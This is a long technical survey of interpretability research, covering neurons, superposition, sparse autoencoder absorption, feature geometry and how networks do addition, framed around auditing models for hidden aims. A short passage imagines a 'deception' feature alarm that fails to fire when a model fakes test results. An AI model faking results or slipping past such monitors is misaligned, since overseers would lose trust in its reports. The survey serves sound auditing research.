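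- From the descriptions, it was possible to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure is the weakest evidence of the three, because random text is an easy comparison. A description such as "places in the western United States" would do quite well for a Colorado neuron, since few random passages mention the region. Passages about Utah would be a harder test. The other two results are better evidence, because a description that was roughly right but missed the neuron's actual function would probably not repair most of the damage and would be unlikely to lead to record activations.

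Shone and Dunlap instead studied neurons' outputs. Each neuron always adds some multiple of the same list of numbers, w, so they could interpret w itself with the J-lens, a tool that lists the words an internal state makes the model more likely to produce. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. When they moved neurons' outputs into other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. If representations had changed from one layer to the next, as earlier work suggested, researchers would have needed a new dictionary for every layer.

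One of their examples shows why it matters whether a researcher studies a neuron's inputs or its output. A neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes the word "John" when the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron combines computer security with the New Testament, and an automated description of when it activates does not mention John. But its output is easy to name and is the same in both cases.

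The 1% figure applies to what a neuron adds on one occasion, so a neuron can still help with unrelated facts on different occasions, as the John neuron does. Whether that neuron counts as polysemantic depends on whether its meaning is defined by what activates it or by what it contributes. Tigges and colleagues try to avoid this problem by asking what a neuron does in its circuits and treating the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary.

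### How many neurons, and on which texts

Even if every neuron has a clear description, there may be too many for anyone to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the pruning experiment on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the largest model needs about 20 times as many neurons on each token as the smallest. The largest is sparser, in that it needs 21.5% of its neurons rather than 37.9%, but it has 36 times as many. The other three families of ordinary "dense" models, which have no router, showed the same pattern less strongly.

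| Model family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Reading the 286,000 neuron descriptions for a single token would take more than three days at one per second. This volume does not make the neurons in large models less legible, and a larger model may just compute more about each word.

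inneratom-ai also found reasons to doubt that the model Tigges and colleagues used was typical. It has a "shared expert", a group of neurons that is always on, which the original test left alone. Counting those neurons, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule, where the headline figure suggests about 8%. Ranking all the neurons together brings this down to 12% for the same loss. The router may flatter the neurons too. If it sends only certain tokens to an expert, the neurons there will look selective partly because they never see anything else. In two other mixture-of-experts models, an ordinary clustering method that sorted tokens into groups made the neurons look almost as selective as the router did. inneratom-ai have not yet run this check on the Goodfire model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

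An auditor rarely needs to follow every neuron active on a token, because most have nothing to do with the answer in question. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes work in which Arora and colleagues traced how models match verbs to their subjects. Circuits made of neurons were about as small as circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features and captured the behaviour about as well. Subject-verb agreement is a narrow task, though, and a hidden aim might affect many kinds of answer through many neurons.

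A separate concern is which texts were used to produce and test the descriptions. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that interpretability was originally meant to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so this choice matters a great deal. The post suggests trying gibberish, malicious prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. For example, a researcher could invent a random process, show the model a series of observations from it and ask for the next one. Because the pattern did not exist during training, no neuron can have a ready-made label for it.

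This objection seems right, and it also applies to the 2.9% rise in loss. Loss is an average over many tokens, so pruning could ruin the model's predictions on rare texts and barely change the average. If a model pursued a hidden aim only in unusual circumstances, an auditor would care about those rare texts in particular.

Researchers can also find meaning where there is none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people in social situations to a dead salmon. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had run many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues argue that several interpretability methods have a similar problem and can produce plausible explanations even for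 networks with random weights. A claim that 90% of neurons are legible therefore needs a figure for how many would look legible by chance. Suitable controls include random directions in place of neurons, which Tigges and colleagues use as a baseline, and an untrained network.

### Where superposition may remain

Some recent results still favour the older view that a neuron usually doesn't carry a single meaning. *Darkness Visible* (2026) sorts the neurons it studies into 27 that can be read individually, which control how information is routed, and about 3,040 that are entangled, which hold knowledge spread over many neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that, in the early image-recognition network AlexNet, neurons give less complete and less clear explanations than principal components, the directions along which the network's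 activations vary most.

AlexNet is weak evidence against Cammarata, who expects older architectures to be messier. The entangled knowledge neurons are a more direct challenge, and Shone and Dunlap offer a possible answer. They agree that facts are distributed, since many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong. But those neurons generally stand for concepts related to the fact, so knowledge can be spread across many neurons that are each readable.

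The connections between a model's parts may be harder to interpret than the parts themselves. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still treat neurons as polysemantic, and add that even a perfect list of features would not make the weights readable. All the features have to communicate through the residual stream, which has too few dimensions to represent each one separately. Two features that never occur together can therefore have a strong connection that serves no purpose. In earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers found that many connections went unused across millions of tokens. The features they linked were never active at the same time, so an auditor who read such a connection literally would describe a process that never takes place.

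Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests a division that would explain much of this disagreement. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, which are in the MLP part of each layer. The argument is that overlap everywhere would cause too much noise, that error correction would probably not be worth it, and that compression is needed much more in the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, 458,752 neurons all write to a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. Linsefors also cites a method for splitting a network's weights into working parts, which found fewer parts than neurons.

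The proposal fits the toy network because nothing happens to h between compression and rebuilding, which makes h more like the residual stream than a layer of neurons. The arithmetic of the five features could be correct and still explain little about neurons. If Linsefors is right, researchers in 2020 saw a real pressure towards overlap but were wrong to look for its effects in neurons.

### Whether a legible neuron is a human category

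A neuron can have one job without standing for anything that people have a concept of. If the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape, it is not polysemantic, but it does not stand for cats or cars either. This revised explanation replaces the unit misfit with a mild concept misfit. The misfit is mild because people can easily see the shape once someone points it out, but anyone who treated the neuron as a sign that the network had recognised a cat would still make wrong predictions.

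Recursive generalisation makes the question harder. The neuron that grew from "iy" to "do it yourself" developed in a way that makes sense, but its triggers have no property in common. Human words often develop in the same way, so in this respect the neuron's category is less alien than it looks. The machine called a crane is named after the bird it resembles, but someone who knew only the two modern meanings might think the shared name was a coincidence.

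But a history that explains how a neuron reached its present triggers may not predict the next one. Someone who knew about "iy" and "diy" could have guessed that the neuron would extend to home repairs, or to other words containing the same letters, and only one of these guesses would have been close. People can also find a chain of associations between almost any two things, so "related" is a weak standard unless something constrains it. A fair test would show raters sets of triggers, some from a single neuron and some combined from different neurons, and ask which were which. If the raters could not tell, the observers would be supplying the relations themselves. inneratom-ai plan a labelling study of Cammarata's 90% figure, which could include such a test.

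Other neurons are easy to describe only in terms of what the model is about to write. The John neuron is tied to a name shared by a piece of software and an evangelist, which have nothing else in common. It therefore does not stand for a person or for a belief about either of them. The closest thing in everyday psychology is perhaps having a name on the tip of one's tongue, but people do not usually explain each other's actions that way. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* also mentions neurons that have no subject matter, though researchers can state exactly what they do. Some regulate how confident a model's predictions are, and others shift the predictions towards common or rare words.

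Some evidence suggests that the categories are not accidents of a single training run. The same survey of earlier work mentions families of neurons that recur in separately trained copies of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Networks that learn from the same kind of text might well converge on categories that help predict the next word but that people never use, whereas arbitrary packing would give no reason to expect the same families to recur.

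Thanks to work from 2026, auditors can now often check a neuron's label against the neuron's output and against new text written to activate it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) finds that neurons help auditors uncover hidden behaviours in models that have had further training. A neuron for "John" or for a V shape can be a useful clue, as long as the auditor does not assume it is the model's idea of John or of a cat.

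## Is a concept stored as a single direction?

The Golden Gate Bridge feature is a direction in Claude's activations. The linear representation hypothesis extends this picture to everything a model represents. In its strong form, it holds that each concept has one direction of its own, and that an activation x is a sum of a few of these directions:

x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a concept's direction, and each a is how strongly that concept is present. Most of the a's are zero on any one input. If this is right, an auditor with the full list of directions could work out which concepts were active at any moment.

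A good deal of evidence supports a weaker version of this claim. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that probes repeatedly find single directions for properties such as sentiment, gender and refusal, and that pushing activations along these directions changes what the model does. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the number of features that a model can store as directions and recover with a simple linear rule can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. But researchers have tested different claims under the same name. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds that definitions of linearity vary from paper to paper, and says that anyone who claims linearity should specify the model, the place in it, the feature and the texts.

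### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

Sparse autoencoders are supposed to find directions for concepts that nobody thought to probe for. An autoencoder takes in an activation x, works out a list f of feature activations, and uses the list to build a copy x̂:

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each column of W_d is one feature's direction, and there are usually many more features than there are numbers in x. Training adjusts the weights W and the biases b to make this quantity small:

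‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with how strongly each feature is active. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could build the same copy from many different combinations of thousands of features, and none of those features would have to mean anything. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms, so a higher λ gives fewer active features and a worse copy. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k most active features.

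This objective doesn't refer to meaning. Researchers hope that the shortest accurate description of an activation will use the model's own concepts. They label the features afterwards, usually by reading the texts on which each feature is most active, so a label mostly reflects where the feature turns on and gives little information about where it fails to.

### Splitting and absorption

The first sign of a problem was that the features depended on the length of the list. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Anthropic's 2023 work on a one-layer model. A small autoencoder had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. A larger one had three, for letters, digits and encoded plain text. Researchers call this feature splitting. Splitting alone is not a serious problem, since both lists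 are easy to read, just as one map might show a country and another its provinces.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a more harmful kind of feature splitting. They asked Google's Gemma-2-2B for the first letters of words, trained a probe for each letter, and looked for the autoencoder feature that best matched each probe. Feature 6510 in one autoencoder seemed to stand for "starts with S". It scored 0.81 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. But it did not activate on the word "short", although the probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it.

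A narrower feature, number 1085, was active instead. It responds to variants of the word "short", such as "SHORT". Its direction overlapped only slightly with the "starts with S" probe (a similarity of 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's), but it was about five times as active, so it added roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction. When Chanin and colleagues ablated feature 1085, the model's preference for the letter S fell far more than when they ablated any other feature. The large effect disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" part of the feature's direction and repeated the test, which showed that the "short" feature had absorbed the first-letter information.

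The training objective rewards an autoencoder for turning off its "starts with S" feature when the word is "short". Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for "short", so that the model's activation is s on "sun" and s + t on "short". An autoencoder with one feature for s and one for t needs both features active on "short", each with an activation of 1, for a penalty of 2. If the second feature points along s + t instead, the autoencoder can copy the activation just as well with that feature alone, leaving the "starts with S" feature off, for a penalty of 1. If every direction must have length 1, the penalty is √2, or about 1.41, which is still less than 2.

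Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data whose true features they knew. They made four features, with the first on 25% of the time and the others 5% each. The autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they were independent, but absorption appeared when the second could be on only if the first was. By the simple count above, the average penalty for this pair is 0.05 × 2 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with it. So absorption can arise even when the linear representation hypothesis is exactly true. It needs only a broad concept and a narrower one that never occurs without it, such as "animal" and "dog".

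"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language-model autoencoder it tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in autoencoders with longer feature lists or fewer features active at once. Its count is probably too low because it omits cases where several features share the absorbed information or the main feature is only weakened.

One remedy is to train nested lists of features, called Matryoshka autoencoders after the Russian dolls. The first part of the list has to produce a good copy on its own, so a broad feature near the start has to activate on "short" even if a narrower feature further down also does. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nested training recovered the true features in an artificial test where an ordinary autoencoder showed absorption. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*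 (2025) reports that nested training substantially reduces absorption and splitting on Gemma-2-2B but does not guarantee that two training runs will find the same useful features.

### Different lists, different units

If autoencoders were finding the model's real units, those with longer feature lists should eventually converge on the same set of features. Leask and colleagues tested whether the features were complete (none were missing) and atomic (none could be broken down further). They trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, with lists ranging from 768 to 98,304 features.

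Researchers tested whether an autoencoder's list of features was complete by adding features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. A feature that improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstructions carried information it had missed, while one that made them worse duplicated information it already had. They found many features of both kinds. For example, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest autoencoder had no close match in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". Reconstruction error kept falling as the autoencoders grew, from 2.72 for the smallest to 1.14 for the largest, so even the largest was probably incomplete.

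To test whether features could be broken into smaller parts, researchers trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions from the first. It split the feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

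The penalty on active features again explains much of this. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. Describing a blue square takes two active features from a list of six, with one for each colour and each shape, but only one from a list of nine, with one for each combination. A long enough list will therefore tend to contain "blue square" even if the model itself never combines colour and shape.

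I would be careful about concluding that Einstein is really a bundle of simpler concepts. The second autoencoder accounted for only about 55% of the variance in the directions it was breaking down, and the rest may include what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German-born scientists. It is safer to conclude that the answer to "does this model have a concept of Einstein?" can depend on which list is used. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try autoencoders of several sizes and use whichever suits the task.

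### What the lists leave out

Every autoencoder also leaves part of the activation unexplained, and researchers call this error dark matter. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that a simple linear rule could predict about half of the error from the original activation, and more than 90% of the variation in its size. Larger autoencoders also mostly failed on the same passages as smaller ones, which suggests that increasing their size alone will not eliminate the error.

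A sparse autoencoder can explain nearly all the variance in a model's activations and still miss much of their content. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes autoencoders for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B that explain 99.96% of the variance. Nearly all of that variance lies along one direction, which the autoencoders copy almost perfectly. In the remaining directions, which the paper treats as the content, they miss 33.0% of the variance. An auditor who saw only the 99.96% figure would think the autoencoders had missed almost nothing. If the dominant direction has a share w of the total variance, the usual score understates the content error by a factor of about 1/(1 − w). Here the factor is about 890, so w must be about 99.9%. Across the models in the study, standard autoencoders missed between 12% and 33% of the content.

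### Days of the week on a circle

Splitting, absorption and dark matter could all be faults in the tool. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) questioned the hypothesis itself in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* by looking for features that need more than one dimension. A feature counts as irreducible only if no choice of axes splits it into features that vary independently or never occur together. Latitude and longitude fail this test if they vary independently. Breeds of dog fail because a dog has only one breed at a time. A circle passes because a point's horizontal position limits its vertical position to two values.

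"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" (Engels et al., 2024) grouped the features of a GPT-2 autoencoder into 1,000 clusters by the similarity of their directions, and used each cluster alone to rebuild the activations. In three of the clusters, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. Two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, also had circles for days and months.

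A circle is a convenient way to do calendar arithmetic. Put Monday at 0° and space the seven days 360/7, or about 51.4°, apart. Friday is then four steps round, at 205.7°, and has the coordinates (cos 205.7°, sin 205.7°), or about (−0.90, −0.43). Adding two days means rotating by 102.9°:

x′ = x cos 102.9° − y sin 102.9° ≈ 0.62

y′ = x sin 102.9° + y cos 102.9° ≈ −0.78

That point is at 308.6°, which is Sunday. One more step reaches 360°, the same as 0°, so three days after Friday is Monday, and the end of the week needs no separate rule. On a single line from Monday to Sunday, a step past Sunday would not lead back to Monday.

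Engels and colleagues then tested whether the models used their circles. Mistral correctly answered 31 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. When the researchers swapped a day's position on the circle for another day's and replaced the rest of the activation with its average, the answer shifted towards the one for the new day. In early layers this worked almost as well as replacing the layer's whole activation, so the model uses the circle to work out its answer. GPT-2 also had circles but got only 8 of 49 weekday questions right, which is about chance, so a model can have the circle without being able to do the arithmetic.

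Later work found that at least one model solves calendar problems by ordinary addition instead of rotation, although rotation would also give the right answer. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied Llama-3.1-8B and found a circle at the word for the day or month. But the model combines this word with the number at a later position, in layer 18, and they could not reliably find a circle at that position until layers 22 to 25. They also copied part of the model's activations from "six months after August" into a plain addition problem. Across such tests with months, the model usually gave the ordinary sum, here 14 (or sometimes 114), and never the name of a month. It had added 8 and 6, and would only later have converted 14 to February.

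### Counting characters along a curve

A clearer case of a model computing with a curved shape comes from predicting line breaks. Much of the text that models learn from has lines of fixed width, so to predict the next token a model has to know when a line is full. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

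In one example, lines can be at most 50 characters long. The last line so far, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42 characters. The next word should be "aluminum", which would bring the line to 51, so the model has to start a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to only 46. The model gets no image of the page, so it has to compute this from the lengths of the tokens.

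Gurnee and colleagues found ten features for the number of characters so far in a line, each active over a range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. Two or three are active at a time. The model's average activations for each count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. This curve is a manifold, a curve or surface along which a quantity is laid out. Moving the activations to another point on the curve changed whether the model broke the line.

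A linear probe, which is a simpler test, would have wrongly suggested that the character count lies along one direction. It predicts the count almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), but a curve that winds through six dimensions can still advance steadily along one of them.

The model needs the curve because storing 150 counts along a single line would mean placing neighbouring counts very close together or making the activations for high counts enormous. It also needs the curve to compare the count with the line width. If each were stored as one number, the attention heads (the parts that carry information between positions) could only multiply them, and the product would keep rising with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line. With curves, a head can rotate one to line up with the other, so that the match is strongest when the two values correspond. In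 the model's ordinary activations, the best match between a count and a width has a similarity of only about 0.25. Inside one of these heads, the best match is close to 1 and occurs when the count is slightly below the width, which indicates that the line is about to end.

One head can't precisely estimate the number of characters left, because its output is similar for 5 and 17. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate. The model then stores the number of characters left and the length of the next word at right angles to each other, so a flat boundary separates words that fit from those that don't.

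Someone writing a birthday card notices that they are running out of room without counting letters, and would not recognise any of these steps in themselves. But Gurnee and colleagues compare the ten features to place cells, neurons in a mouse's brain that are each active when the mouse is in one part of its surroundings.

### In defence of single directions

Some researchers still defend single directions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) argues that a circle is compatible with them, as long as single features can reproduce it. The paper recovers the geometry of the months using only how active each of twelve month-related autoencoder features is, ignoring where their directions point. The same approach works for colours. On this account, the circle reflects which features tend to be active together.

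*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) explains how such circles could arise. The toy network with five features and two numbers also arranged its features around a circle, but only because it lacked room, and any order would have worked equally well. The order matters if some features tend to occur together, as neighbouring months may do in ordinary text. Compressing them can then arrange the months in calendar order around a circle that the network never uses to calculate. The paper allows an exception for features that encode a value, such as a coordinate, which may not behave like simple directions.

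I think this exception fits Llama's circles better than the line-length curve. The circles could be a by-product of compression, since the model does its arithmetic elsewhere. The curve is harder to explain this way, because attention heads compute with its shape. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* calls the strong hypothesis, that every feature is a single direction, "almost certainly false", though many features are close enough to a single direction for linear methods to be useful.

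### Curves and weights as new units

Researchers have responded first by allowing features to have more than one dimension. Engels and colleagues proposed that an activation is a sum of a few low-dimensional features, some of which are one-dimensional. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) develops a similar "weak" linear hypothesis, which combines single directions with curved components.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, asked how an autoencoder represents a concept that lies along a curve. It can use a small group of features that work together along the whole curve, or it can tile the curve, with each feature covering one stretch. They found an untidy mixture of the two. This would explain earlier findings that two training runs can produce different lists of features, since there are many equally good ways to tile a curve,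 and that steering with one feature can fail, since it can push the activation off the curve. They suggest looking for groups of features that tend to be active together or to exclude one another, but concede that this is unreliable when features respond to several things.

Steering has changed in the same way. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), researchers moved activations along a fitted curve instead of a straight line. They found that distances along the curve matched the size of the changes in the model's output.

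But a smooth curve through a set of points does not prove that the model uses the space between them. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this with the seven days of the week, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. When an activation was moved steadily around the ring in an early layer, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. The smooth changes in the earlier work came from steering in layers close to the output.

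Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the gaps between days on the ring meant anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" shifted the activation towards Tuesday, as if the ring recorded the time of day. Gupta and colleagues found the same shift, but it was at most 6.3°, when neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction off the ring changed it by one to two hours. The gaps did not represent uncertainty either. When a sentence left it unclear whether a flight was on Monday or Tuesday, the activation moved towards the centre of the ring, along the line for one of the two days. An auditor would therefore have been wrong to interpret the midpoint as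 either "Monday night" or "Monday or Tuesday". Days are discrete, however, so the result may not hold for colours or other continuous quantities.

A more radical change is to decompose the weights instead of the activations. As *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains, activation methods have not given a settled list of parts, and training writes whatever mechanisms a model has into its weights, so it is natural to look for them there. The aim is to write the weights as a sum of components:

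W = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …

For any one input, a few components should be enough to produce the model's output, and removing the rest should make little difference. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) treats components that pass such tests as candidates for the network's mechanisms. In a common version, each component has the form P = uvᵀ, so Px = (v · x)u. Its output is u scaled by how far the activation x points along v. The method still uses directions, but as the inputs and outputs of an operation, and it does not assume that a whole concept lies along one of them.

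The first method of this kind needed too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings for all but very small networks. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made it more practical and recovered known mechanisms in toy models more accurately. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied a related method to Qwen-3-8B. They point out that weights, too, can be split in more than one way, and they narrow the choice by tying each component to the activation features it reads or writes. This may help, but weight decomposition still has the problem of rival lists.

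So far, the curved structures that researchers can explain represent things people already have words for, such as days, months, colours and the length of a line. This favours the faulty-tools view, but researchers found most of these structures by looking for familiar quantities. When Engels and colleagues searched GPT-2's 1,000 clusters, eight scored higher than any of the three calendar circles, and they could not tell whether they had failed to interpret some of the high-scoring clusters. Gurnee and colleagues say their geometric approach is much harder to apply when nobody knows in advance what quantity to look for, as would be the case with an unknown aim.

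### When a silent feature looks like an absent concept

Suppose an auditor finds a feature that seems to be active whenever a model misleads a user, labels it "deception", and sets an alarm on it. If the autoencoder also has a narrower feature for faked test results, that feature may have absorbed the broader one. The alarm would then stay silent when the model faked a test result, and the auditor would have no reason to suspect a problem, because the label fits every example that activates the feature.

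Ablation would not necessarily reveal the mistake. Switching off a feature that is already inactive changes nothing, so the auditor might conclude that deception played no part in the answer. Similarly, someone who relied on feature 6510 would conclude that Gemma could not identify the first letter of "short". A person who could give the first letter of "sun" and "ship" but not of "short" would have a strange gap in their knowledge. The list of features makes Gemma appear to have this gap, although it can give the first letter of all three words.

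An active feature is therefore much better evidence that a concept is present than an inactive one is that it's absent. Before trusting that inactivity, an auditor has to test the feature on varied examples in which the concept is certainly present, and for each miss find out which other features represent the concept instead. Where labelled examples exist, a trained probe is a useful check, since none of the autoencoder features in the first-letter tests matched the probes' accuracy. Searching for features with similar directions is not a safe substitute, because the feature that absorbed "starts with S" had a similarity of only 0.12 to the probe, low enough for most searches to miss it.

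## Do models reach answers by the steps a person would take?

Most people learned at school to add on paper one column at a time, from right to left, carrying when needed. Addition is a good test of whether a network's steps resemble a person's, because researchers know both the right answer and the usual human method. They have found several other methods inside networks, and they disagree about how different these methods are.

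### Addition on a clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. The network received the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon memorised them, but failed on most of the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it learned to add the remaining pairs too. This pattern is called grokking.

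The method it had learned is easiest to follow on an ordinary clock, which adds modulo 12. Take 9 + 7. The hours are 30° apart, so 9 is at 270° and 7 is at 210°. Together they make 480°, which is one full turn plus 120°, or 4 o'clock. The network stores each number as the cosine and sine of its angle, and combines them with two formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

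sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

For 270° and 210°, the cosine of the sum is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × (−0.5) = −0.5, and the sine is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87. These are the coordinates of 120°. The network then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(30° × (9 + 7 − c)). The right answer, 4, scores 1. Its neighbours, 3 and 5, score 0.87, and 10, which is opposite 4 on the clock, scores −1.

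On a clock with 113 hours, neighbouring numbers are only 3.2° apart, so the right answer would beat its neighbours by less than 0.002. The network solves this by running several clocks at different speeds and adding up their scores:

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

If the five clocks are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the numbers on either side score about −2. Beckmann and Queloz explain that a fast clock produces sharp peaks but too many of them, so the network needs several clocks whose peaks coincide only at the right answer.

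The evidence for this account is unusually good. Scores of this form explain 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved its accuracy. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometry in a model that generates its answers as images.

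The network's accuracy on its training pairs stayed close to perfect while it moved from memorised answers to the clock method, so tests on those pairs alone would not have revealed that its procedure had changed.

### The pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some used a different method. These networks also place the two numbers on a circle, but then take the point halfway between them. On an ordinary clock, the midpoint of 9 and 7 is at 240°, 0.87 of the way from the centre to the rim. The midpoints for 8 + 8 and 10 + 6 are also at 240°, and the midpoint for 1 + 3 is opposite, at 60°. Every pair that adds up to 4 on the clock has its midpoint on this line through the centre. The network only has to find which line is nearest to the midpoint, which is like finding which slice of a pizza a piece of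 pepperoni is on, with opposite slices counted as the same.

The scores for the two methods, where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, are:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 1 for 8 + 8, 0.87 for 9 + 7, and 0 for both 1 + 7 and 2 + 8, because the numbers in each of those last two pairs are on opposite sides of the clock. A pizza network with only one circle therefore cannot distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. The networks mostly make up for this by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, while a clock network got every sum right.

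A person would find it odd to be worse at adding numbers that are far apart on a clock. But the complete pizza network answered every sum correctly, so no one would be able to identify its method from its answers alone.

The method a network learns depends on small details of its design. The clock has to multiply numbers together, which attention heads can do, while the pizza only needs absolute values, which ordinary neurons can easily compute. When Zhong and colleagues gradually weakened attention, networks switched sharply from clocks to pizzas, and wider networks switched sooner. Many networks used neither method, even for a task this simple. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones, arranged their numbers in clear circles. Others had lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

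These results also changed how researchers check such explanations. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) calculates that the clock formula explains 81% of the variance in the scores of an idealised pizza model, and that the pizza formula does equally well on an idealised clock model. A researcher who knew only one formula could easily mistake a decent fit for proof. Zhong and colleagues instead measured whether the score of the right answer depends on how far apart the two inputs are, because the two methods differ on this.

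*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are nevertheless versions of one procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 4 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves 1 when divided by 3 and 0 when divided by 4. In both kinds of network, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and only the right answer is in every set. So whether two networks add in the same way depends partly on how detailed the description is.

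### Three accounts of addition in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three of them (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B) add whole numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent each number as a position on a line and on circles where positions repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line and a circle together make a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase.

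On the circle that repeats every 10, each unit is 36°, so for 36 + 59, the two numbers are at 216° and 324°. These angles add up to 540°, which is the same as 180°, the position for a last digit of 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, each unit is 3.6°. There the angles add up to 342°, the position for 95, but a small error would give 94 or 96. The circle for 10 is therefore good for finding the last digit, and the circle for 100 gives the approximate size.

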